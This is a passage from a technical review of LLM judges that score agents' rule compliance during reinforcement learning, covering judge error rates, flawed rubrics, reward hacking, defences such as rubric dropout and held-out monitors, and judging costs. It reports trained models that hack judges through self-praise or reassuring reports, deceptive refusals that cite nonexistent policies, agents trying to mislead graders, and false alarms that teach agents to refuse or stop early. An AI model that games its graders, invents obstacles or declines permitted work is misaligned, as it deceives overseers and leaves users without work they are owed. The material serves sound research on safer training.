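| Mishra and colleagues, rules needing judgment | 90% | 73% | about 6 | 2% |

The confidentiality judge needs a smaller penalty than the authorization judge, yet far fewer of its reports would be correct. Developers who care mainly about deterrence might prefer it, but it would penalize many more compliant agents.

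A judge's error rate can depend heavily on its design. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks*, from Microsoft researchers, describes a judge that rarely passes failed web tasks, whereas two earlier judges passed more than 45% and 22% of them. The new judge's rubric items don't overlap, and it scores the process separately from the outcome. Browserbase, a browser-agent company that worked on it, presents it as a source of training rewards. But the error rates are for judging whether the agent completed the task, so they don't show how well the judge would detect broken rules.

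### Longer trajectories

Wang and colleagues found that judges' accuracy dropped sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several did worse than chance. This estimate probably rests on few examples, because even the category with the longest trajectories averaged only about 6,500 tokens. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as the number of turns increased. Language-model judges scored 60.2% on trajectories with up to five turns, 71.8% on those with 16 to 20, and 65.8% on those with more than 30. The mix of tasks also changed with length, so the effect of length is hard to isolate.

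False alarms have a more predictable relationship with length if a judge checks each tool call separately. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which tested such a checker on 114 recorded trajectories, points out that one false alarm is enough to flag a whole trajectory. If each of $n$ calls has an independent false-alarm probability $p$, the probability for the trajectory is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The recorded trajectories averaged 15 calls. If the judge made independent errors on 1% of calls, it would wrongly flag 14% of compliant trajectories of that length and 63% of those with 100 calls. To wrongly flag only 3% of compliant 100-call trajectories, it could make an error on only about one call in 3,300. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the share wrongly flagged may rise more slowly with length.

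### When the rubric is wrong

Sometimes the judge applies the rubric correctly and still gives the wrong reward, because the rubric is wrong. A better judge doesn't fix this and may even follow the faulty rubric more faithfully.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics written by language models. Its benchmark has 169 questions that can't be answered from the documents supplied, so an honest answer has to admit this. For each question, a model wrote a rubric, and an attacker model wrote an answer designed to score well on it. A judge then scored that answer and an honest one. A verifier checked the attacker's answer against a list of claims that the documents did and did not support. The rubric failed if the attacker's answer was dishonest and scored at least as high as the honest one.

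One question required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no prevention trials, but one rubric item gave full marks for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, and on 36% to 98% of 45 questions chosen for their difficulty. Rubrics based directly on the certificates never failed on those 45, but the verifier used the same certificates, which favours these rubrics. Swapping the judge among three models on 60 examples changed no final result. This suggests that the rubrics, rather than the judge, caused the failures, but only ten of the examples included a dishonest answer.

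Telling the rubric-writing models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. The best model's failure rate fell from 36% to 22%, but the change could have been due to chance. More detailed rubrics didn't reliably help. On the hard questions, rubrics from seven of the 11 models did no better than a generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed items exactly which false claims to make.

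The benchmark tests written answers rather than agents' actions, but its questions resemble the impossible social media task. In that task, a rubric item such as "the post shows the required time" would score the administrator takeover above a safe stop. The benchmark's attacker was also told to exploit the rubric. In a small test without an attacker, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 questions. The highest-scoring answer was dishonest 27.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a randomly chosen answer. Flawed rubrics can therefore still improve behaviour when no attacker is trying to exploit them.

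### Disputed boundaries

Measuring recall and false-positive rates requires people to agree on what counts as a violation. Developers sometimes want agents to find shortcuts, as OpenAI points out, so reasonable reviewers may label the same trajectory differently.

Suppose that out of 10,000 trajectories, 200 contain clear violations and 300 others contain disputed shortcuts. The judge reports 160 of the clear violations, all 300 shortcuts, and 285 of the remaining 9,500 trajectories. The same reports are 21% correct if the shortcuts are acceptable and 62% correct if they are violations.

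Qin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed only the model that checked answers against the certificates. With the same rubrics, answers and judge scores, the measured failure rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on which model did the checking. An accuracy figure for a compliance judge therefore means little unless readers know who set the labels and how they treated borderline cases.

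Developers can settle some disputes by stating in each task which shortcuts are acceptable. If a case remains unclear, the judge can mark the item "not applicable" so that it adds no reward or penalty. This prevents the judge from enforcing a rule nobody agreed on, but then nothing offsets the outcome reward, which favours the shortcut if it works.

### What false alarms teach an agent

An agent can avoid false alarms by staying away from whatever tends to cause them. If the false alarms recur, training will discourage legitimate work along with violations.

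One result is that agents refuse tasks or stop early when they don't need to. Suppose a safe stop earns 0.5, λ is 1.5, and the judge never wrongly reports an agent for stopping. If the agent completes the task within the rules with probability $p$, and the judge's false-positive rate is $f$, trying earns $p - 1.5f$ on average. At a 3% false-positive rate, trying earns more than stopping when $p$ is above about 0.55. At the 29% rate from the registrar cases, $p$ would have to exceed about 0.94, so training would encourage the agent to abandon tasks it could complete 90% of the time.

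Long tasks can have the same effect without a bonus for stopping. With a 1% chance of a false alarm on each call and λ at 1.5, the expected penalty is about 0.21 for a compliant attempt with 15 calls and 0.95 for one with 100. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to finish in fewer calls, even if that means skipping checks that would make its work safer.

Judge errors can also train agents to ask for confirmation too often. If a judge often fails to notice that the user has already approved a booking, as the judge in *PROBE* may have done, the agent learns to ask twice because a repeated approval is harder to miss. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, reported in May 2026 that coding agents facing unclear tasks "have learned to ask well, but not when to ask". It didn't trace this to false alarms, but the finding shows that knowing when to ask is a separate skill from asking well,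 and a compliance penalty alone won't teach it.

Judges can also reward the wrong explanation for a refusal. In Plan-RewardBench, they often preferred an agent that claimed to lack the necessary tools over one that explained that the request was harmful. Training on those verdicts could teach an agent to hide its real reason for refusing.

To detect these problems, developers need test cases that look like violations but aren't. Qin and colleagues included 48 questions with clear answers, 36 of which resembled the impossible ones, and rubrics from three models ranked the correct answer first every time. But the generic rubric that did badly on the hard impossible questions also made no errors in 36 checks on answerable ones, so the test could detect only very crude mistakes.

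### Reducing the errors

The most direct remedy is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's and estimate $r$ and $f$ separately for each rubric item. This takes many examples when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 trajectories would contain about 20 violations. If the judge caught 16 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With a 3% false-positive rate, the minimum λ could then be anywhere from 1.10 to 1.88. Developers can add violations deliberately, as Mohammadi did, but these may be easier to catch than natural ones.

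Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires a large sample. Mohammadi's result of no false alarms in 100 clean runs is compatible with a rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 2% of trajectories contained violations, only 36% of reports would be correct. The labels can also be wrong. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) first labelled trajectories by the scenario they came from, then read all 600 individually and changed 32 of the labels (5.3%).

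Using several judges helps if their errors are independent. If three such judges each have 80% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, a majority vote has 90% recall and a 0.26% false-positive rate. At a 2% violation rate, 87% of the violations it reports would be real, compared with 35% for a single judge. But judges that share a rubric or training data, or lack the same evidence, will often make the same mistakes. *Catching One in Five* cites 2024 research in which models detected few of the errors in other models' responses, and sampling several verdicts from the same model didn't help.

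A second check on reported violations takes less compute than a full panel, because the judge reports only a small share of trajectories. The checker in *AgentPolicyForge* quotes the relevant rule and the evidence, then rejects a finding if, for example, the rule was optional or didn't apply to that agent. If this step removed 80% of false reports and 5% of correct ones, the share of reports that are correct would rise from 35% to 72%. The minimum λ would rise slightly, from 1.30 to 1.33, because recall would fall. The second check mainly protects compliant agents and does little to strengthen deterrence.

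Shi and colleagues recommend using code for every rubric item that code can check accurately and a judge for the rest. Code eliminates random error, but a mistake in the code recurs every time it runs. To demonstrate this, they corrupted the most important number in each of 38 office documents. The coded checkers had given every correct version full marks, and none of them failed the corrupted version. The score stayed at 100% in 25 cases and dropped by between 0.4% and 10.7% in the other 13, where averaging limited the drop. They now test checkers on deliberately damaged work and use pass-or-fail gates for crucial facts.

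Developers can also correct the reward for known error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) added random errors to a math grader, rewarding 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of right ones. With a correction for these rates, training worked nearly as well as with a perfect grader. For a compliance penalty, the equivalent correction replaces each verdict $v$ with $(v - f)/(r - f)$. Within a group, this has the same effect as dividing λ by $r - f$, so it only raises the penalty to make up for the judge's average error.

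That average can hide large differences between kinds of violation. Suppose four-fifths of violations are of one kind, which a judge catches 95% of the time, and the rest are of another, which it catches 20% of the time, so its overall recall is 80%. With a 3% false-positive rate and $g = 1$, a λ of 1.5 makes the first kind unprofitable but leaves the second profitable. As training removes the violations that the judge usually catches, more of those that remain are the kind it usually misses, and its overall recall falls towards 20% even though the judge hasn't changed.

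## How trained models exploit judges

The calculations so far assumed that the judge's recall for each kind of violation is fixed. But an agent can learn to make the same violation look better, for instance by writing a more reassuring report. Take a judge with 80% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, a λ of 1.5, and a violation that raises the task reward by 1. The violation raises the expected penalty by 1.5 × (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 1.16, so the agent gets more reward on average by complying. If a new way of describing the work cuts recall to 60%, the added penalty falls to about 0.86, and the agent gets more reward by breaking the rule.

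### What a judge's score is made of

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

For a compliance judge, $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the agent obeyed its constraints. The bias $B$ is the predictable effect on the score of anything other than the agent's conduct, such as a confident tone or a claim to have followed the rules. The noise $\epsilon$ is the judge's random error, which mostly cancels out over many attempts. By this definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

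Training can increase both true quality and the bias in the judge's score, and it increases whichever is easier to increase. Early on, that may well be true quality. Suppose four of eight attempts comply and score 1, four don't and score 0, and half of each group adds a reassuring report, for which the judge wrongly adds 0.1. Under GRPO, complying raises an attempt's advantage by about 2.0, and the report raises it by about 0.2. Once all eight attempts comply, only the report separates their scores, and dividing by the standard deviation increases its effect on the advantage to 2.0. Noise in real scores would soften this effect, but the effect may be one reason exploitation often appears late in training.

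### Training against a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ and $B$ separately. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a bias of their own. In their environment, CHERRL, the open model Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge, based on the same model, checks for one of four irrelevant features (self-praise, certain words, a particular format or phrases of blessing) and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has it.

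Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following and health questions, with one bias in each run. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of bias and question type, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, they suspect that the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the model to discover it.

How soon the model started exploiting a feature depended on how often that feature accompanied good work early in training. This was measured with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it. Certain words and blessings had ratios of 0.91 to 1.09, and the model started exploiting them by step 116. Once exploitation started, most of the features spread quickly.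 The format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Training with a biased reward could leave the model with lower scores than it had before training. Without an added bias, training raised the model's score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, from 31.7 to 33.3, and its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, training lowered the scores to 23.7 and 36.1.

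A bonus of 0.5 is large, since an answer counted as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5. The biases of real judges are probably smaller and more mixed up with one another. Still, the odds-ratio result is worrying for compliance judges. Because an agent that kept the rules can truthfully say so, claims of compliance will probably accompany real compliance at the start of training. If a judge scores such claims too generously, agents would probably learn to exploit this early in training, though the evidence comes from only six runs on written answers.

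### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the biases that judges already have in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions for five passes through the data. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and relatively weak model, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in the reward.

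Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric items that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge similarly on medical questions.

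This was hard to predict from the judge's accuracy before training. On answers from the untrained model, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts gave credit wrongly. Part of the later rise could be an artefact, because an item that switches back and forth between pass and fail also counts as newly credited, and such items make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But HealthBench results suggest that the answers did get worse. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each set-up had only one training run.

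The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, treated something the answer only implied as stated, or accepted something related to what the item asked for instead of the thing itself. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A judge of compliance could plausibly make all three errors. If an item requires approval before a risky action, a judge might pass an agent that asked but didn't wait for a reply, one whose user sounded positive but didn't approve, or one with approval for a different action.

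A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

The rubrics' content may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on items that rewarded inclusion, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on items that rewarded correctness or omission. Compliance rubrics have the opposite imbalance because they consist largely of prohibitions. An agent can't satisfy a prohibition by adding material, but it can satisfy nearly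 all of them by doing nothing. The outcome reward discourages doing nothing on tasks the agent can solve, but a generous bonus for stopping weakens this effect.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge is harder to mislead if it reasons at length before giving a score. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and used its scores to train smaller judges, some that reasoned before scoring and some that didn't. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

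Every model trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking the reward. It earned nearly perfect scores from its own judge while its scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the hacking. Models trained with reasoning judges seemed to do much better, because their scores from GPT-OSS-120B also rose, slowly at first, then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

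Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers and found that the models had learned to deceive both judges. Every answer declined the user's request, justified this with a policy that didn't exist, and then declared the refusal correct. The strategy still deceived GPT-OSS-120B after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions several times, even with rules aimed at this exact behaviour.

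The deception also worked on a judge that played no part in the training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 89.6% on the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 judged answers by comparing them in pairs. That put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The two Qwen models trained the same way scored much lower, so not every model learns a strategy that transfers to a new judge.

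The small judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict any of this. The table shows their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Final scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, not trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
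| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 85.9 | High, through deceptive answers |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 89.3 | High, through deceptive answers |

The judge with rubrics agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more often than any of the reasoning judges did, yet models trained with it still hacked the reward. Models trained with the reasoning judges got high scores only if those judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. These judges may have learned its weaknesses along with its standards, so the outputs they wrongly scored high also got high scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

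### From written answers to actions

These experiments grade written answers, where the model produces everything the judge evaluates. When a judge grades a long sequence of actions instead, the environment supplies part of the evidence, and a recorded command that overwrites the security settings is harder to explain away than a weak paragraph. An agent trained against a judge that reads tool calls may therefore find it easier to obey the rules than to persuade the judge that it did.

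This protection is uneven across the illustrative rubric for the social media task. The first three items depend mainly on tool calls, while the items on stopping safely and reporting truthfully depend heavily on what the agent writes. The deceptive refusals suggest that the safe-stop item is especially vulnerable, because an agent that invents an obstacle and declines the task is imitating the behaviour the item rewards. The item applies only once the permitted methods have failed, but that condition helps only if the judge checks the tool results instead of trusting the agent's account.

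An agent can also persuade a judge through its tool calls. It chooses the commands, writes comments in its code and creates files whose contents later come back as tool results. A judge that treats this material as independent evidence is partly relying on the agent's own account.

Evidence from agents is thinner. Mahmoud and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that how well rubric-based evaluation resists gaming, including when it is used with agents, "remains underexplored". In *PROBE*, the flight-booking experiment, violations were concentrated in rules that an error-prone judge helped to score. This is consistent with exploitation of the judge, but those rules may also have been easier to break. OpenAI saw agents try to mislead automated graders during the July evaluations, and an investigation by Redwood Research and the AI evaluation group METR found the same. OpenAI says none of the attempts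 it observed affected the logs its graders read. The agents were not learning from rewards at the time, so the attempts show that they were willing to deceive a grader but not how far training would have improved their methods.

### Stronger judges and changing rubrics

A stronger judge is the best-supported defence, since it gave credit wrongly much less often in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't correct an incomplete rubric, though, and the deceptive refusals show that a small model can find weaknesses in a much larger judge. Switching between judges during training would help only if their weaknesses differed. The weak and strong judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, and one deceptive strategy worked on several models, so the weaknesses of judges from different companies may not differ enough.

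Another approach keeps the judge and varies the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes some rubric items from the reward at every training step. All attempts in a group are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to prevent a shortcut that satisfies one item from earning a reward every time. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

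One study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for measurement only. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores diverged on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

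Dropout raised the average score late in training by up to 3 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. Removing 30% to 50% of the rubric items worked best. Removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none, as did instead giving more weight to the items on which attempts differed most. Peak scores hardly changed, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. Even with dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 16 to 18 points on ResearchQA.

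The 3-point gain is also uncertain. It comes from a run of the 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 26.2%, against 23.2% without dropout, but a repeat with the same settings averaged 23.1%. The 7-point gain is larger than this variation but rests on a single pair of runs. A version that removes similar items together beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but the earlier pair of runs suggests the opposite for the 4-billion-parameter medical model.

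Dropout could undo the penalty for breaking a compliance rule. Suppose two of eight attempts take the administrator route on the impossible task, λ is 1.5, and only one item covers the breach. Each violator gets an advantage of −1.73 when the item counts and +1.73 when dropout removes it, because only the task reward is left. The average advantage is −0.69 at 30% dropout and zero at 50%, where even a perfect judge wouldn't deter the breach. Having several items cover the same breach would reduce the problem, unless dropout removed them together. Exempting compliance items from dropout seems essential. Yang and colleagues mention such an exemption but didn't test it.

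### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before an agent finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, for doing this with rubrics that language models write. One model produces a bad answer that passes every item. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails an item and a reviewer model finds that the other valid items are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

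On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single step. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%, perhaps because some of those defects were imaginary and the repairs penalized good answers.

Models trained on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. But GPT-4.1 judged all of them, and Liu and colleagues had shown that a trained model can deceive GPT-4.1. The advantage persisted after corrections for length and style, and RubricArmor calls this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. The quality judge's mistakes can also end up in the rubric.

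The approach should suit compliance rubrics because a developer can build a trajectory that plainly breaks a rule and check whether it still passes every rubric item. Building one requires taking actions in a working environment rather than writing a paragraph of text, so each attack would take more work. The approach also finds only the weaknesses the attacker thinks of, whereas training may involve millions of attempts.

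### Detecting exploitation during training

None of these defences is complete, so developers need to notice when exploitation begins. In the dropout experiments, the stronger judge graded test answers every 20 steps to detect it. That judge's tokens cost about 20 times as much as the training judge's, so using it was too expensive for every attempt but affordable for occasional checks.

Those checks may help more than dropout itself. Stopping the ordinary 8-billion-parameter runs at their peaks would have given 31.2% on HealthBench-Hard and 67.5% on ResearchQA, while the best dropout runs averaged 30.1% and 57.4% late in training. Chance inflates a peak somewhat because it is the highest of many readings, but that is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap on ResearchQA. Stopping early also ends any learning that didn't depend on exploiting the judge.

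A held-out judge is useful only while its weaknesses differ from those of the training judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, its scores would have risen rapidly just as the deception became common. Developers can also make a held-out judge less useful by repeatedly using it to choose between training runs, because this selects for models that it rates highly.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's requirements. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's scores, by contrast, kept rising to the end. For agents, the equivalent would be to test whether an agent acts as though the constraints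 were in its prompt even when they aren't.

Comparing attempts from different points in training can reveal hacking that isn't apparent in a single attempt. CHERRL's developers built an agent that reads the training log without access to the true scores, compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and searches for when it began. Its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps across six hacked runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed the hacking in three of the six. Every run in this test contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

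A program or human readers can provide the held-out measure of compliance instead of another language model. The program can compare the machine's settings before and after a sample of attempts, and people can read some of the highest-scoring trajectories in full. Human readers found the deceptive refusals by reading the answers after two language-model judges had given them high marks.

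## What judging whole trajectories costs

Stronger judges, repeated verdicts and held-out checks all make the reward more reliable, but they require language models to process more text. A developer pays for those tokens, for repeated calls when a judge checks rubric items separately, for hardware that sits idle until verdicts arrive, and for people to write and check the rubrics.

### An estimate for one training run

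NVIDIA reports generating about 1.2 million rollouts during reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Super, an open model for agents. If each rollout has 50,000 tokens and the judge costs $4 per million input tokens, reading every rollout once would take 60 billion tokens and cost $240,000. Checking 20 rubric items in separate calls, paying for the whole transcript each time, would cost $4.8 million.

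Only the number of rollouts comes from NVIDIA. The assumed length of 50,000 tokens is probably too high for that model's mix of tasks. NVIDIA trained the model on software engineering in a separate stage because those rollouts are slower and usually need longer contexts than the rest, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). But 50,000 tokens could be too low for an agent that works for hundreds of steps.

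The assumed token price matters even more. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge at $0.50 per million input tokens. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives $0.25 for GPT-5-mini and $0.04 for an open model with about 9 billion parameters.

| Judge | Price per million input tokens | One reading of every rollout | 20 separate checks, no reuse |
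|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | $4.00 | $240,000 | $4,800,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 | $15,000 | $300,000 |
| Open model, about 9 billion parameters | $0.04 | $2,400 | $48,000 |

These figures leave out the cost of the judge's output. If Gemini 3 Flash wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning about each rollout, at $3 per million output tokens, that would add $18,000 to the $30,000 for reading. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Is Not Free* that reasoning made judges much more accurate on structured checks such as math and code, but helped little or lowered accuracy on simpler evaluations. Tracing permissions through a long log seems closer to the structured checks, so a compliance judge may need the extra tokens.

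RubricEM trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to research questions and write reports. Over 1,400 training steps, the judge scored about 358,000 trajectories of at most 26,624 tokens each, so reading them once cost no more than about $4,800. Another set of calls compared the attempts at each question to write rubrics, which could have doubled that. The run also reserved 10,368 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $26,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. By this rough estimate, with one call per trajectory and a fairly cheap model, the judge's reading cost at most a little over a third as much as the GPUs.

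### Repeated calls and waiting

The judge in *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, rereads the full trajectory, including up to 100 screenshots, for every rubric item. This is expensive but practical for a benchmark, which runs far fewer attempts than training does. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) calls dozens of judge calls per sample prohibitively expensive in large-scale agent training, and describes training a smaller judge instead.

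RubricEM's judge scores all the items for a trajectory in one call. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues estimate that their judging costs 60% to 70% less than in DR Tulu, an earlier system that scored each rubric separately. The two systems also used differently priced models, so the saving doesn't come only from combining the calls. But when one call scores every item, a single misreading of the log can affect several verdicts.

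Caching can make separate calls much cheaper. A server can store its processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it for later prompts that start the same way. In Wan and colleagues' server logs, each new request about a trajectory reused the whole of the previous one. If the transcript comes first and the rubric item last, 20 checks on a developer's own hardware may therefore cost little more than one reading. If an outside provider charged a tenth of the normal price for reused tokens, 20 checks would cost 2.9 times as much as one, or about $700,000 instead of the $4.8 million they would cost without caching.

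Waiting for verdicts can also slow training. *MCAIR* (2026) measured judge calls at about one to three seconds each on fairly short trajectories. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a training batch size of 8,192. If that counts rollouts, judging a batch with two-second calls would take more than four and a half hours one call at a time, or about 33 seconds with 500 calls at a time. The developer therefore needs enough judging capacity to run many calls in parallel.

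*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training a search agent took 8.8 hours on four GPUs with ordinary GRPO, and 11.7 hours on five GPUs when one of them ran a judge. The paper describes this as a 33% increase in time, but it is a 66% increase in GPU-hours.

Wan and colleagues reduced the wait by having their judge describe each step while the environment carried out the next. Overhead, most of which was waiting for the judge, fell from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction. The same approach would work for a rule that a single action can break, but the judge can't decide whether the final report is truthful until the agent has written it.

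### Human work

The cost of writing rubrics depends on the number of tasks, not the number of rollouts. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes half an hour per rubric, rubrics for 3,000 tasks, the number in Scale AI's experiment, would cost $150,000. That is more than it would cost to have any one of the three cheaper judges in the table read every rollout once.

Checking the rubrics takes more time. NVIDIA advises developers to score 50 to 100 outputs before training and inspect the scores by hand. This should reveal gross errors, but a sample this small will usually contain too few violations to measure recall.

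Careful labeling takes much more work. For a benchmark of 278 trajectories, Wan and colleagues had an annotator check every label twice. An AI agent then flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and two people reviewed them. They corrected 12 and discarded seven cases on which they couldn't agree. An independent expert still agreed with only 80.9% of the final verdicts.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to automate some of the work of writing rubrics. A program repeatedly revises a rubric's text until the judge's verdicts better match the known outcomes of a small set of trajectories. The environment can supply those outcomes if the rubric judges task success, but if it judges compliance, a person would usually have to label which trajectories broke a rule.

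Judging whole trajectories also requires building infrastructure. In their survey of AI agent evaluation, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note that evaluating some agents on a single benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting the considerable engineering work.

### Cheaper arrangements

Running coded checks before a language-model judge can reduce costs. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) turns the judge's criteria into a set of programs and sends cases to a language model when the programs' votes are inconclusive. Labelling with the programs alone cost 45 to 50 times less than labelling with GPT-4. For compliance, a system that skipped the judge whenever the programs found nothing would miss violations that the programs can't detect.

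A small judge can also read everything and pass doubtful cases to a larger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, found that this worked better than sending the larger judge random cases at the same cost. The savings vary a lot. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that this approach matched the best language-model judge on seven datasets for between 5.6% and 46.8% of its cost. On another dataset, the best arrangement sent 98.5% of cases to the larger judge and saved almost nothing.

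If the $0.04 model in the estimate above reads every rollout and passes 10% of them to the $4 model, the total falls from $240,000 to $26,400. But if the small judge confidently clears 15% of violations and the large one catches 90% of the rest, together they catch 76.5% of violations. An agent can also escape detection by deceiving just the small judge, because the large one never reads a trajectory that the small one has cleared.

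Small judges are especially weak at finding the step that went wrong. SeekJudge's 9-billion-parameter judge was nearly as good at deciding whether an attempt had succeeded as a GPT-5.5 agent that cost about 100 times as much. It scored 74.2 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the GPT-5.5 agent scored 77.9. But the small judge found only 33% of the faulty steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were faulty. These faults were mistakes at the task, not broken rules, but if a judge made similar errors when looking for broken rules, it would be hard to penalize the right action.

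Another option is to have a language model write the rubric items for each type of task before training, as Zhang and colleagues do in TRCA, which gives credit to individual steps. During training, TRCA checks the items against what the environment shows after each action, without calling a judge. This removes nearly all the cost of judging, but it works only if the environment's responses settle each item. A judge usually has to read a user's message, for example, to decide whether it gave permission. Rubrics written in advance also don't adapt to new behaviour, whereas RubricEM keeps writing new items during training, which takes 32 of the 288 judge calls per batch.

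Finally, judging can be made cheaper by having the judge read only part of each trajectory. In *MCAIR*, GPT-4o-mini processed about 1,160 tokens per episode when it saw only the final answer and 4,960 when it saw the full trajectory. Reading only the last 30% of every rollout would cut the $240,000 estimate to $72,000. But if violations are equally likely at any point and leave no trace later in the rollout, the judge can catch at most 30% of them, and the agent can learn to break rules early.

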